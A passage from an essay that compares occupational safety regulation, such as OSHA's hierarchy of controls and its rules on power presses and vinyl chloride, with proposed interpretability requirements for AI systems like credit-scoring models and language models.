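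| Substitution | Cuts the part with an enclosed laser instead | Brings other hazards, such as fumes |
| Engineering control | Fits a guard, or a light beam that stops the press when a hand breaks it | Someone may remove or bypass it |
| Administrative control | Trains workers and puts up warning signs | A tired worker may forget |
| Protective equipment | Gives workers gloves | Gloves don't stop a press |

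Prevention through design, the workplace version of safety by design, means making these choices before the product and the machine are built. At that stage an engineer can remove the stamped part with a few changes to a plan, whereas a factory that already owns the press will probably settle for a guard and some training. Regulators differ in how far they encourage this approach. The National Academies note that the US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator tends to get involved near the end.

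The type of rule also affects which level a firm chooses. A design standard might require a wire-mesh guard of a certain thickness, while a performance standard might require only that no hand can be under the press when it closes, which leaves the firm free to use a laser instead. Limits on chemicals in the air are mainly performance standards, so foundries could change their resin instead of installing fans. But OSHA often adds a preference for engineering controls, because respirators are cheap and workers may wear them badly.

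A detailed condition can also make a useful rule ineffective. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use presses that start automatically when a sensor detects that the worker's hands are clear. European factories had used them safely and productively. But OSHA also required an independent organisation to certify each system, and no organisation took on the job, apparently because the fees would not have covered the risk of lawsuits. Six years later, almost no American factory was using the sensors. The proposal to certify every AI agent could fail the same way if insurers and auditors feared being sued for damage done by agents they had approved.

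### Where AI differs from a factory

OSHA could act on vinyl chloride because doctors had diagnosed a rare cancer in people who worked with it, but a borrower refused by a faulty credit model may never learn that the refusal was wrong. No public register records wrongful refusals as insurance claims record injuries, so researchers could not easily repeat the California study for lenders. The harm from opaque models is more like occupational disease, which even OSHA struggles to count. Of the 2.3 million American cases recorded in 1992 in which workers missed further days of work, only 105,000 were illnesses, partly because a disease may appear years after the exposure that caused it.

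If the benzene test applied to AI, a regulator would have to show that opacity itself creates a significant risk. The pneumonia network that rated asthma patients as low risk shows how it could, but no hospital used it, so there are no deaths to count. Opaque models may still be harmful, but without such figures, supporters of interpretability requirements have weaker evidence than OSHA had for its best-known rules.

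Whether a remedy is available varies more within AI than between AI and factories. Lenders can choose additive credit-scoring models that predict nearly as well as black boxes, much as foundries could already buy a safer resin. Large language models are closer to the lead smelters, because a rule requiring companies to explain them fully would depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Companies might respond as the smelters did, by relying on weaker measures while the regulator tolerated it. Vinyl chloride offers some hope, since no plant had shown that it could meet the new limit when OSHA set it. But chemical engineers knew where the gas was leaking, while AI researchers often can't locate the fault.

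Employers also recover part of what they spend on safety, because when a worker is injured, the company pays higher insurance premiums and loses an experienced employee. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses the interest it would have earned, but the applicant bears most of the harm. This strengthens the argument for a legal duty, because the bank has less reason to act voluntarily, but it also makes the duty less likely to pay for itself.

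Foreign competition may be less of a problem for AI rules than for factory rules. A US factory rule raises the cost of domestic cloth but not of imported cloth. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to anyone who sells a covered system in the EU, so an American supplier of credit software has to meet the same requirements as a German one. European developers could still be at a disadvantage in other markets if they could not afford to make a separate version for customers at home.

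AI changes much faster than presses or spinning machines. OSHA based its forecast for the power press rule on an analysis that was several years old, and the risk of lawsuits had since grown enough to deter the certifiers. Methods for interpreting language models have changed substantially within a year. A rule that required a particular method could be out of date before it took effect, which is an argument for specifying what an explanation has to achieve instead.

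### A guard or an inspection window

The most important difference between the two kinds of measure is how they prevent harm. A guard keeps a hand out of a press even when the operator isn't paying attention. A window in the machine's casing prevents an injury only if the operator looks through it, understands what is wrong and can stop the machine.

Most interpretability requirements give people information about an AI system's output, such as a refusal notice or a heatmap. This information helps only if the person reading it acts on it, so these requirements belong with training and warning signs near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. OSHA's overestimates for training rules are a reason not to expect too much from such measures, as is the experiment in which heatmaps failed to alert most clinicians to a biased model.

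Software companies already sell AI tools that explain their recommendations to dangerous industries. In the British Safety Council's *High-stakes AI*, Pulkit Parikh, a scientist at the safety software firm VelocityEHS, says oil and gas companies may refuse to buy AI tools that cannot be explained, because workers' lives may depend on understanding a recommendation. Parikh has a commercial interest in this prediction, but also acknowledges that explanations don't help staff who approve every recommendation, and wants employers to reward people who question the software.

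A readable model can sometimes include a built-in safeguard as well. Equifax's constraint on how missed payments affect a score holds whether or not anyone inspects the network. Doctors need a readable additive model to find a false pattern about asthma, but removing the pattern is what protects every later patient from it.

Interpretability also resembles the instruments that measure gases. People cannot smell vinyl chloride until it reaches about 3,000 times the legal limit, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes a plan to drop some respirator training. Workers need a meter to know whether the ventilation works, even though the meter doesn't clean the air. Government scientists had recommended a limit of 0.1 parts per million for ethylene oxide, but in 1984 OSHA would not go below 1 part per million because no instrument could reliably measure lower levels.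 Researchers developed better instruments within about three years. Regulators may face a similar obstacle with language models, because they cannot enforce a limit on dangerous internal behaviour until someone can measure it. Spending on better measurement could make stricter rules possible later.

Faults also have to be fixed once they are found. The California inspectors could cite a firm for breaking the rules and make it fix the problem, which is probably one reason injuries fell. An American borrower who receives four reasons for a loan refusal can correct a mistake in her own records, but she can't make the bank fix its model. If the fault is in the model, someone with authority over the bank has to find it and order a change.
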